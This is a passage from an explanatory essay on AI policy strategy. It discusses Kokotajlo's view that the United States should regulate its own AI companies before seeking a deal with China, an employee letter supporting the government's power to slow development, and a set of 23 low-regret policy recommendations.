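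In Plan A, almost nothing important happens until China agrees. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this may have been a mistake, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. China would have more reason to take the offer seriously, and the rules would do some good even if the talks failed. He accepts that regulating first might let China catch up slightly, but expects the effect to be small because Chinese developers rely heavily on US progress.

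Some people in the industry supported this. That summer about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying the government should be able to slow AI development, and Kokotajlo says OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were less sure that slowing down would be worth it. They looked for measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small, would not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and would not create a regulator that somebody could easily misuse. They found 23, including more openness about how far companies have automated their own research.

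Advocates who take this approach can also show more easily that they made a difference. A proposal for a chip register or a training program for inspectors is specific enough that outsiders can compare it with what the government adopts, and notice if officials keep the part that helps them race and drop the rest.
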